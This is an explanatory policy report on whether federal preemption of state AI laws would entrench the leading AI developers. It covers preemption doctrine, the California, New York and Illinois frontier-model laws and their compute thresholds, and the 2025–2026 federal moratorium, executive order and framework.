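# Would federal preemption of state AI laws entrench the leading AI developers?

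## What would preemption do, and what would count as entrenchment?

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. When Congress legislates, it can leave state rules standing, limit them or remove them. Since 2025, Congress and the White House have tried to limit or remove state laws on artificial intelligence. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, President Trump called in November 2025 for "one Federal Standard" in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and a December executive order set the aim of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

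Supporters of preemption say that only large companies can afford to comply with a "patchwork", meaning differing state laws that one company must follow at the same time. Some opponents say that a single national rule would suit the leading developers and make them harder to displace. The leading developers are the few companies with the most capable models and the largest budgets, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

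### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", even when state law conflicts with it. Most court disputes over preemption are therefore about what Congress meant to displace. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, sorts the cases by how Congress showed that intent.

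Express preemption occurs when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from making laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and in 1992 the Supreme Court relied on that clause to block state guidelines on how airlines advertise fares. Conflict preemption needs no such clause. It applies when a company cannot obey both the federal and state laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The Court has given the example of a federal law that bans the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law that bans the sale of those with less than 8%. No seller could comply with both, so the state law would fall. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states may not regulate it at all, even with rules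 that agree with the federal ones. Nuclear safety is such a field, but in 1983 the Court let California halt new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because the state's concern was economic rather than about radiation safety.

Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. The Court reads the airline clause as permissible because it gives airlines a right to operate subject only to federal constraints. Sources differ on whether Congress could preempt state AI laws without replacing them. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a historical survey for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, read the Court as requiring an accompanying federal scheme that regulates private conduct. Adkins and colleagues describe a looser test, which a clause can meet by conferring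 a right on private companies. On their account, Congress might be able to bar state AI laws without enacting federal rules, as long as it worded the bar as a freedom for AI developers.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Preemption clauses also differ in how strict they let states be. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and leaves stricter state rules in force. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favours strong regulation, cites the Clean Air Act, under which California and Connecticut have adopted tougher air quality standards than the federal ones, while laxer state standards are preempted.

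Ceiling preemption is a federal rule that states may not exceed. The federal statute on medical devices, for example, bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A ceiling can also come from a court. In 2000, the Supreme Court ruled on a state-law suit against Honda over a car with no driver's airbag. The Court held that federal law blocked the claim because federal regulators had deliberately left carmakers a choice among restraint systems, even though the statute's preemption clause did not cover such lawsuits. One statute can contain both a floor and a ceiling. The Clean Air Act sets a floor for air quality but forbids states to write their own emission standards for new cars, with an exception that lets California seek a waiver.

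A moratorium is a ban on state AI laws for a set period, with no federal rule in their place. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, stresses that it pauses state authority without permanently nullifying the laws already on the books. The House of Representatives passed one in May 2025, and the Senate removed it from the bill weeks later. *Null Preemption* (Nash 2010) gives that name to this kind of arrangement, in which the federal government chooses to have no rule and also bars state rules. One of its examples is the passengers' "bill of rights" that New York passed after airline passengers had sat for hours on the tarmac, often without food or water. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2008 under the airline clause, and the federal transportation department did not issue its own protections until the end of 2009, so passengers had neither in the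 meantime.

Nash thinks such gaps are rarely justified. The exception is when the federal government has concluded that regulation is not worth its cost and state rules would impose substantial costs on other states. Advocates of an AI moratorium do argue that state rules affect other states, objecting that California and New York would end up setting policy for the whole country. But they have mostly not argued that regulating AI is not worth the cost. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, reports that supporters of the 2025 moratorium generally promised a federal framework later and did not claim that AI needed none.

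How many subjects a preemption clause covers is separate from how strict it lets states be. One-to-one preemption displaces only the state rules that have a federal replacement. In Bullock's illustration, Congress protects whistleblowers at AI companies and requires transparency from developers of frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, in the laws at issue). In exchange, it displaces only state AI laws on those two subjects, so state rules on self-driving cars would survive. Such a clause can still be a ceiling, barring states from stricter rules on the subjects it covers. The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a broader trade, which Bullock treats as a good starting point. It would create a federal transparency regime and, in return, preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental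 health for three years.

Small differences in wording can move these boundaries. The essay *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* disputes Bullock's reading of a 2026 bill that would displace certain state laws on AI development. Bullock, as the essay quotes the argument, expects courts to look at whether a state law has the effect of regulating development. The essay objects that this misstates the bill's terms and traces the whole disagreement to one missing word.

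### When Congress has preempted before

Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed past preemption in aviation, car emissions, food labels, nuclear power, medicines and genetically modified food. Congress usually replaced the state rules with a federal one, and usually acted after conflicting state laws had started to appear but before they were well established. Its aims were to stop state laws from fragmenting a national industry, to restrain a state whose rule might spread nationwide, or to use expertise that only the federal government had.

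California set the first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. The industry opposed them, then argued that California was a special case that other states need not copy. Carmakers asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits. Congress authorised federal standards in 1965 and preempted state standards in 1967, with an exception for California. For genetically modified food, one state's law was enough to prompt federal preemption. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that replaced it.

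The airline act is a difficult case for the claim that Congress always replaces the state rules it preempts, because it reduced federal regulation and barred states from regulating the same matters. Bullock answers that the act covered fares, routes and services, on which Congress had decades of experience, and left in place state laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilot licences. By contrast, the 2025 moratorium would have covered almost every state law aimed at AI.

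These patterns describe what Congress did, and Fu and Phillips-Robins say Congress did not always get it right. Their survey also does not track which companies gained. They concluded in September 2025 that the feared chaos of conflicting state AI laws had not materialised, but that was before California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier developers. Their distinction between building models and using them is more durable. They regard building models as a national industry with large economies of scale, while states have long experience in areas where models are used, such as mortgage lending.

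### Two claims that can both be true

The first half of the dispute is the claim that the patchwork of state laws favours large firms. A fixed compliance cost does not grow with the size of the firm. If keeping up with a set of state laws cost every company $2 million a year, it would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 million and 0.02% of the revenue of one that brings in $10 billion. Each new state law that differs from the others adds to the cost. The claim holds if real costs look anything like this and if the laws bind small firms at all, which some of the frontier laws do not.

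The other claim is that if one federal body makes every decision, companies have only one body to persuade, and those with the most staff in Washington are best placed to do it. The worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, calls a ceiling a "unitary federal choice" and warns that it can freeze rules in place, because no state legislature or jury is left to try something else. Free-market writers see this stability as the attraction, since manufacturers can plan when they know the rules. Even an honest regulator can slow newcomers down. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics fault the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for imposing burdens well beyond the best trade-off between safety and efficiency, and that a sole regulator can become a bottleneck.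 Such a delay presumably hurts a company already selling a product less than it hurts a challenger, a company trying to reach the frontier or take customers from the leaders.

Both claims can hold, because each compares one arrangement with a lighter one. Laws differ in how much of each effect they produce. A moratorium removes the patchwork and creates no regulator. A floor creates a federal regulator and leaves much of the patchwork in place. A ceiling removes the patchwork on its subject and gives one body sole authority over it, so the two effects oppose each other. Whether it entrenches the leading developers depends on the size of each effect and on what the federal rule contains. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) illustrates why the contents matter. It is a ceiling, because it forbids member states to add their own obligations on the largest platforms for the purpose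 of keeping markets open, but it was written to restrain those platforms.

### What would count as entrenchment

Entrenchment here means that a rule makes it lastingly harder to enter the market or overtake its leaders. Anyone can assert that a law has this effect, so the claim needs testing.

Economists have long disagreed about what counts as a barrier to entry. George Stigler defined it as a cost that newcomers must bear and established firms do not. Joe Bain measured barriers by how far established firms could hold prices above cost without drawing newcomers in. The difference matters for AI rules because a duty that applies equally to everyone is not a barrier in Stigler's sense.

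Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, uses a small model to show what Stigler's definition misses. Buyers demand a quantity Q = 1 − P at price P. Firms compete by choosing how much to sell, production costs nothing, and each newcomer must first sink a sum F that it can never recover. If N newcomers join one incumbent, each firm earns 1/(N+2)² before entry costs, so N newcomers will enter only if F is below that figure. For a single newcomer the limit is 1/9, about 0.111. If entry costs 0.10, one rival enters and the price falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If newcomers and the incumbent must also each pay a compliance cost of 0.02, F rises to 0.12, nobody enters, and the price stays at 1/2. The incumbent's payment doesn't affect whether rivals enter, so a rule that imposes the same cost on every firm can still entrench the incumbent.

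The same added cost of 0.02 can also have no effect. If the entry cost is 0.07, exactly one rival enters with or without it. The test is therefore whether a rule keeps out challengers who would otherwise have entered, which depends on how large its cost is relative to their other costs. A reporting duty may cost little compared with training a frontier model but be a serious expense for a small company that sells an AI hiring tool.

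Market share is easier to measure, but it can mislead. In *Why Barriers to Entry are Barriers to Understanding*, Carlton (2004) draws on John Sutton's work to point out that fierce competition can leave few firms in a market, so high concentration may be a sign of strong competition. A better sign of entrenchment would be that the leading companies were losing share or trading places before a rule took effect and then held their share afterward.

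Carlton's main complaint is that discussions of barriers to entry ignore time. It matters whether rivals take one year or ten to erode an advantage. Lawmakers have had to choose specific periods. According to the notes to Britain's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the competition authority must look at least five years ahead to decide whether a company's power is entrenched, meaning "neither small nor transient". The European Union presumes an entrenched position once a platform has exceeded certain user numbers in each of three years. Five years is a long time in AI. When Bullock wrote in November 2025, ChatGPT had been public for less than three years. For AI developers, the natural measure is how long a challenger needs to match the leaders' models, with the rule and without it.

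A judgement on preemption should compare it with the state laws that would otherwise apply, including those likely to pass later, much as the British authority must consider what would happen if it did not intervene. Compared with no regulation at all, almost any federal rule looks like a burden on newcomers.

The remaining test of entrenchment is control over the rules. Under the British act, a company is strategically significant if it can set "the rules of the game" for other businesses, as a search engine does when it favours web pages in a certain format. A federal AI law could give the leading developers similar control if their safety practices became the standard that every challenger had to meet. That could happen well before market shares changed.

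Leading firms may favor a rule that meets none of these tests. Food manufacturers who lobbied for national nutrition labels in the late 1980s feared having to follow many different state labelling laws, and a single national label spares both large and small producers from that. Repealing a law that binds only the largest AI developers is harder to judge. It relieves them of compliance costs that smaller challengers never had, but it also removes a requirement those challengers would have faced as they grew. So a leading developer's support for a bill is a reason to examine it, but doesn't show whether the bill would entrench the leaders.

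Safety is a separate question from entrenchment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses operators and keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear facility. Such a regime can both keep newcomers out and prevent accidents. A moratorium could lower costs for challengers but leave no public check on catastrophic risk, which in the state frontier laws means the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or to around a billion dollars of damage in one incident. The economic case against entrenchment also has limits. In Schmalensee's model, an extra rival always helps customers, but its sunk entry costs can exceed their gain, leaving society worse off overall.

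## Which state AI laws would be displaced, and whom do they bind?

The wording of the preemption clause would determine how many state laws it displaces. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026, is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but they could still regulate how companies offer and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), expects the clause to affect three frontier-model laws most: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft's preemption so broad that the bill as written would do more harm than good. Both the narrow and the broad readings are plausible because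 many state laws combine duties about building a model with duties about selling it.

### Three states, one template

The three frontier laws, in California, New York and Illinois, bind very few companies. Each covers "frontier developers", the companies that train a frontier model, and puts its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. New York's amended act and the Illinois law share California's core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

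Under that template, a large developer publishes a safety framework. It explains how the company decides a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. When the company releases a new frontier model, it publishes a report with a summary of its risk assessments. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model.

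The states let each company decide what its framework contains. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 sets no particular standard and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

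| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Compute threshold | more than 10^26 operations | same | same |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | more than $500 million | same | same |
| Published safety framework | yes | yes | yes |
| Report on each new frontier model | yes | yes | yes |
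| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership filing with the state | no | yes | yes |
| Annual outside audit | no | no | yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

A company that already complies with SB 53 could use most of the same framework and model reports in New York and Illinois. There, it would have to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and file and update statements about its ownership. The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, would also make large developers share the state's cost of running the law.

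The audit is the main addition. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require one. Under the Senate's text, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it the unredacted documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and on the developer's internal controls, and the developer publishes a redacted copy. Because the audit checks compliance, an auditor could find that a company had fully followed a weak framework.

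Illinois can also reduce duplication by designating a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own and also requires independent audits. A developer that meets the designated rule counts as complying with the Illinois act to that extent. The act has no equivalent provision for California's or New York's rules, so developers still have to comply with each state's law separately.

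Judging by the table, the three state laws are closer to a common model than a patchwork, since a company that met the strictest version of each duty would satisfy nearly all of their requirements with one set of procedures. Davis Wright Tremaine also sees a common regulatory model emerging, while Levi and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, say that Illinois has added to a patchwork. Illinois lawmakers presented their act in much the same way as Davis Wright Tremaine. Dougherty (2026), reporting on its signing for Capitol News Illinois, described a state-driven national standard and cited lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market.

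California may soon diverge from the template. The state has enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations (private assessors that would judge the safety of AI systems), and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. In November 2026 the Governor published recommendations that go much further (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would replace the frameworks that companies write for themselves with baseline state standards for all AI companies, let the state order the shutdown of a model in an emergency, and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. These are still proposals, but a federal ceiling on the same subject would block them too.

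### What the frontier laws ask of a challenger

A company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million a year has lighter duties. When it releases a frontier model in Illinois, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who disclose dangers. It does not need a safety framework or an audit. The penalty clauses in Illinois and California name only large frontier developers, so the smaller company's duties carry no matching fine.

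These duties are unlikely to keep out a company that can afford a training run on that scale. Once its revenue passes $500 million, the company also has to write a framework and, in Illinois, start annual audits. The first audit duty arises 90 days after the company qualifies, if that date falls after the start of 2028. The three laws impose no duties on a new company that never trains a frontier model.

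### The laws that do reach small firms

State AI laws mostly affect smaller companies when they sell or use a system that makes decisions about people. Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, passed in 2024, was the broadest attempt to regulate such systems. It covered "high-risk" AI that makes or heavily influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. Companies that built or used these systems owed a duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A business using one would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's effects and tell people when it was making an important decision about them. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of these duties, but the act had no compute threshold, so it applied to a start-up with a CV-screening tool as well as to Google.

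Colorado's act was delayed even without action by Congress. State lawmakers postponed it from February to 30 June 2026. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing it, which froze state investigations while a lawsuit went ahead. So the state law that advocates of preemption could most easily cite as a burden on small firms was stalled before anyone could measure what it cost them.

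California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, is less demanding but applies to more developers. Anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians must post a summary of the data used to train it, including whether the data contain copyrighted works or personal information. The duty extends to a company that substantially modifies someone else's model, such as by training it further on its own data. A ten-person firm that adapts a freely available model may therefore have duties under AB 2013 but none under SB 53. The law is also hard to place on either side of the Great American AI Act's dividing line, because it concerns how developers train models but applies only once they offer them to the public.

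Hiring is where a small employer is most likely to face several sets of AI rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers with even one employee in the state to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring or promotion, and has forbidden uses that have a discriminatory effect. California's regulations on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, apply to employers with five or more workers and require them to keep records for four years. New York City requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. An employer recruiting in all three places cannot meet these rules with one document. A preemption clause limited to model development would probably leave these rules in place because they concern how employers use AI.

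The argument about small firms therefore does little to support narrow preemption, which would remove the laws that bind only companies with the means to train frontier models and leave in place most of the laws that small businesses must follow. A moratorium like the one proposed in 2025 would have relieved small firms too, by suspending protections for job applicants and borrowers.

### How many state AI bills become law?

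The large counts of state AI bills often cited in this debate overstate the burden, because most bills die. *AI Policy Contagion*, a critique of state regulation from the free-market think tank R Street, puts the number of pending bills with some connection to AI at more than 1,500. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and Built In cites a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures of more than 100 laws adopted in 38 states in the first half of that year. That suggests that about one bill in ten passes, although the two figures cover different periods.

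Fewer still affect companies. The Future of Privacy Forum found 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could directly or indirectly affect private-sector AI, DC Journal reports. That is about a fifth of the total, and most of the 210 failed. Many of the other bills deal with government agencies' own use of AI, political deepfakes, or similar matters. Only three states have a comprehensive law on frontier developers.

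Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, have been the busiest area of state AI lawmaking. Tech Policy Press (2026) counts more than 100 bills on them in 2026. California and New York passed companion chatbot laws in 2025, and six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed them in 2026. These laws can bind a small app developer.

Whether that growth makes a patchwork depends on how much the laws differ. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a socially conservative think tank, reviewed the state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found an emerging consensus that could serve as a model for a federal framework. R Street, from the opposite side, complains that bad ideas are "contagious" and spread from state to state. Both describe states copying one another. Copying gives a company more laws to track but makes them easier to satisfy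 together, so the number of laws is a poor measure of compliance costs.

### Does the 10^26 threshold still catch the leaders?

Lawmakers chose computing power as a stand-in for capability. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and more of it has generally produced a more capable model. It becomes a weaker stand-in when better methods produce the same ability with less computing, as has now happened at Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relayed on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

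The state laws still cover Anthropic, because a single training run above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, whether or not it releases the model. Under SB 53, as the National Law Review summarises it, a frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The Illinois Senate's text uses the present tense, "trains, or initiates the training of", so it is less clear how long an old run counts. Kaplan's "most" also implies that some 2026 models may have exceeded the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the commentator Vladimir Nesov guessed that these were Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and probably Opus 5.5.

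Many of the duties, however, apply only to particular models. Suppose a large developer trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then releases another that took 0.6 × 10^26. The company is still a frontier developer, and its framework must still cover the larger model. But the Illinois text requires a release report only for frontier models, and the new one falls below the computing threshold. If the new model caused a serious incident, the act would encourage but not require the company to report it. The definition of catastrophic risk also refers only to frontier models, so the ban on false statements about that risk and the protection for employees who warn of it would not apply to the smaller model. Anthropic publishes detailed safety reports on its models anyway, but these laws would not require it to continue doing so for models below the threshold.

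The Illinois definition adds the computing used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that took 0.8 × 10^26 operations at first and another 0.3 × 10^26 in reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered. A company therefore cannot train a covered model a little more and count only the added training. The definition does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Read literally, it would count the computing used to train the smaller model but not the larger one.

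A company that stays below 10^26 operations on every model is outside the laws altogether, however capable its models are and however much it earns. This is good for competition, since an efficient challenger could reach the frontier without having to produce a framework, a report or an audit. But the public could learn least about the developers that reach dangerous capabilities with the least compute. Efficiency gains can quickly weaken the threshold. Nesov calculates that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with about 10^26. Those inputs are guesses, but any similar gain would have the same effect.

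A lower threshold would bring many of these models back into coverage. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to Congress would start at the same figure. That threshold would cover a model that took 0.6 × 10^26 operations to train, but it would also cover smaller companies' models unless lawmakers added a revenue test. It would also become outdated, as the old one has.

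California's Department of Technology must give the legislature recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold is simple and predictable, but outsiders have trouble verifying it, since Kaplan says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Testing a finished model's abilities would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but a developer would not know whether it was covered until training ended. The department can only make recommendations, so the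 10^26 compute threshold stays until the legislature changes it.

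## How has Washington tried to override the states so far?

California can revise its compute threshold only while Congress leaves it the power to do so. Between May 2025 and June 2026, Congress and the White House tried five times to take such powers from the states, but none of these attempts had displaced a state AI law by the end of that period. The 2025 attempts would have taken away state laws without a federal rule to replace them. By June 2026, two members of the House were offering federal audits of the leading developers in return.

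### The 2025 moratorium

The ban that the House passed in May 2025 would have lasted ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it covered state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that facilitate AI. States could still have applied general laws, such as those against fraud, to companies that use AI. Bullock says Congress would have replaced the displaced laws with "essentially nothing".

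Republicans had attached the ban to a budget bill that the Senate could pass with a simple majority, so Democrats could not stop it alone. Much of the resistance came from Republicans. In a later letter (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025), House Democrats counted 17 Republican governors among the ban's opponents, along with 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups.

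Senators first cut the ban to five years, but the compromise collapsed. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, forced a vote on removing the ban (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026), and on 1 July 2025 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, because some of those 99 senators had presumably been ready to accept five years and, without the compromise, had little reason to vote publicly for a ban that was going to fail.

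### The attempt in the defence bill

By November, supporters of a ban were trying to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass. About 80 House Democrats wrote to the leaders of both chambers on 26 November to oppose the move. They objected that Congress had already rejected the idea and that using such a bill would avoid the normal committee debate. They also pointed to Utah, a Republican state, which had passed rules on AI disclosure in 2024 and amended them a year later to address mental health chatbots.

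They mainly objected that Congress would be stopping the states without protecting anyone itself, and said they were ready to work on "robust federal legislation". Lori Trahan, one of the signatories, released the Great American AI Act with Obernolte just over six months later. A bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general also wrote to Congress that month, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

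The attempt to put the ban in a defence bill failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). The most likely reason is a shortage of votes. A defence bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so the ban's supporters needed Democrats but offered them no federal rule in exchange.

### The executive order of December 2025

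President Trump then acted without Congress, signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) on 11 December 2025. He gave three reasons for it: a patchwork of state laws makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups"; some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models; and some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. Colorado's AI Act was the only state law he singled out.

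An executive order cannot itself preempt state law, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, and an order is only an instruction to the President's own officials. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only under powers Congress has given it. Trump's order therefore told his advisers to draft a preempting law for Congress to consider and required officials to carry out the rest "consistent with applicable law". In the meantime, it put pressure on the states through lawsuits, funding and federal agencies.

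The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that make AI models alter truthful outputs or that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The disclosure category could include a transparency law such as California's SB 53, if a court agreed that publishing a safety framework is compelled speech.

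As far as federal law allowed, the order made listed states ineligible for the "non-deployment" part of the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, a $42.5 billion federal fund for extending high-speed internet. It also told other agencies to consider attaching conditions to their discretionary grants. Under such conditions, a state that already had an offending law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the grant.

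The order also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state rules on AI outputs conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. It told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. That standard was the only part of the order that could have replaced state rules with a federal one, and the FCC did not have to start work on it until the Commerce Department had published its list.

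The order exempted state laws on child safety, AI data centres and the state's own use of AI, but only from the bill that Trump's advisers were to write. It did not bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

According to Broadband Breakfast, the technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed it. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, separately objected to any preemption by the Federal Communications Commission.

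### Lawsuits and funding after the order

The first court case was in Colorado, where Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on 9 April 2026 to block the state's AI Act before it took effect. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first time since the order that the federal government had sought to invalidate a state AI law. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the department claimed the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination. The department did not argue preemption. In its statement, it objected that the act exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The equal protection argument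 would be of little use against the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which deal with catastrophic risk.

It is also unclear how much the order influenced the lawsuit. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force, though the firm thinks the order may well have prompted the case. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on xAI's request to block it. The legislature then replaced the act with SB 189, which Bullock calls less onerous and more business-friendly. The federal lawsuit may have hastened the change, but state lawmakers had postponed the original act well before the Justice Department became involved. In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a new federal proposal against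 state AI laws. The proposal still cited the Colorado act, which the state had already repealed.

In August 2026, the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of people. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without making the government a party to the case.

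The threat to withhold broadband funding has had less effect. When Jenner & Block wrote about the Colorado case, the Commerce Department still had not published its list of onerous state laws, which was due in March. Without the list, it was unclear which states would lose broadband money, and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline had not started to run. In June 2026, Broadband Breakfast described legal uncertainty about the programme but named no state that had lost funds. The threat may still have discouraged some legislatures from passing new laws, although Illinois lawmakers passed their frontier act anyway.

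### The March 2026 framework

The order asked for a bill, but the White House released a set of recommendations instead. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March, called on Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that the White House framework binds neither Congress nor federal agencies.

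The framework would bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that it is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. States also could not penalise developers when someone else uses a model to break the law, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. They would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

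The White House proposed some federal rules in return. Services that minors are likely to use would need age checks and features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and Congress would consider protecting people against unauthorised AI replicas of their voice or likeness. For frontier models, the framework offered almost nothing to replace the state laws. Congress would ensure that national security agencies had enough technical expertise to understand what the models can do and plan for the risks, but developers would not have to publish a safety framework, report incidents or submit to audits. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, preferring existing regulators and industry-led standards. On catastrophic risk, the proposed "national standard" was therefore close to a moratorium with no expiry date.

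Free-market groups approved of the plan, which the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* presents as important for the economy and for competition with China. The plan's prospects in Congress were poor, as the title of Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Heads for Uphill Battle in Uncertain Congress* (2026) suggests. Blackburn, who had forced the vote against the moratorium, was promoting her own national AI bill.

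### What Mythos changed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic told the administration about Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities that the company considered too dangerous for public release. Steidler's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* treats Mythos as essential to understanding why Congress needs to legislate. Bullock describes a sharp change in the administration, which for months had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI and had mostly dealt with AI by trying to preempt state safety laws. After Mythos, senior officials spoke of balancing innovation and safety, and some considered requiring developers to obtain a licence before releasing a frontier model, much as drug companies need approval for a new medicine. The order Trump signed on 2 June was milder. It set up voluntary testing of models' offensive cyber abilities before release, led by the National Security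 Agency.

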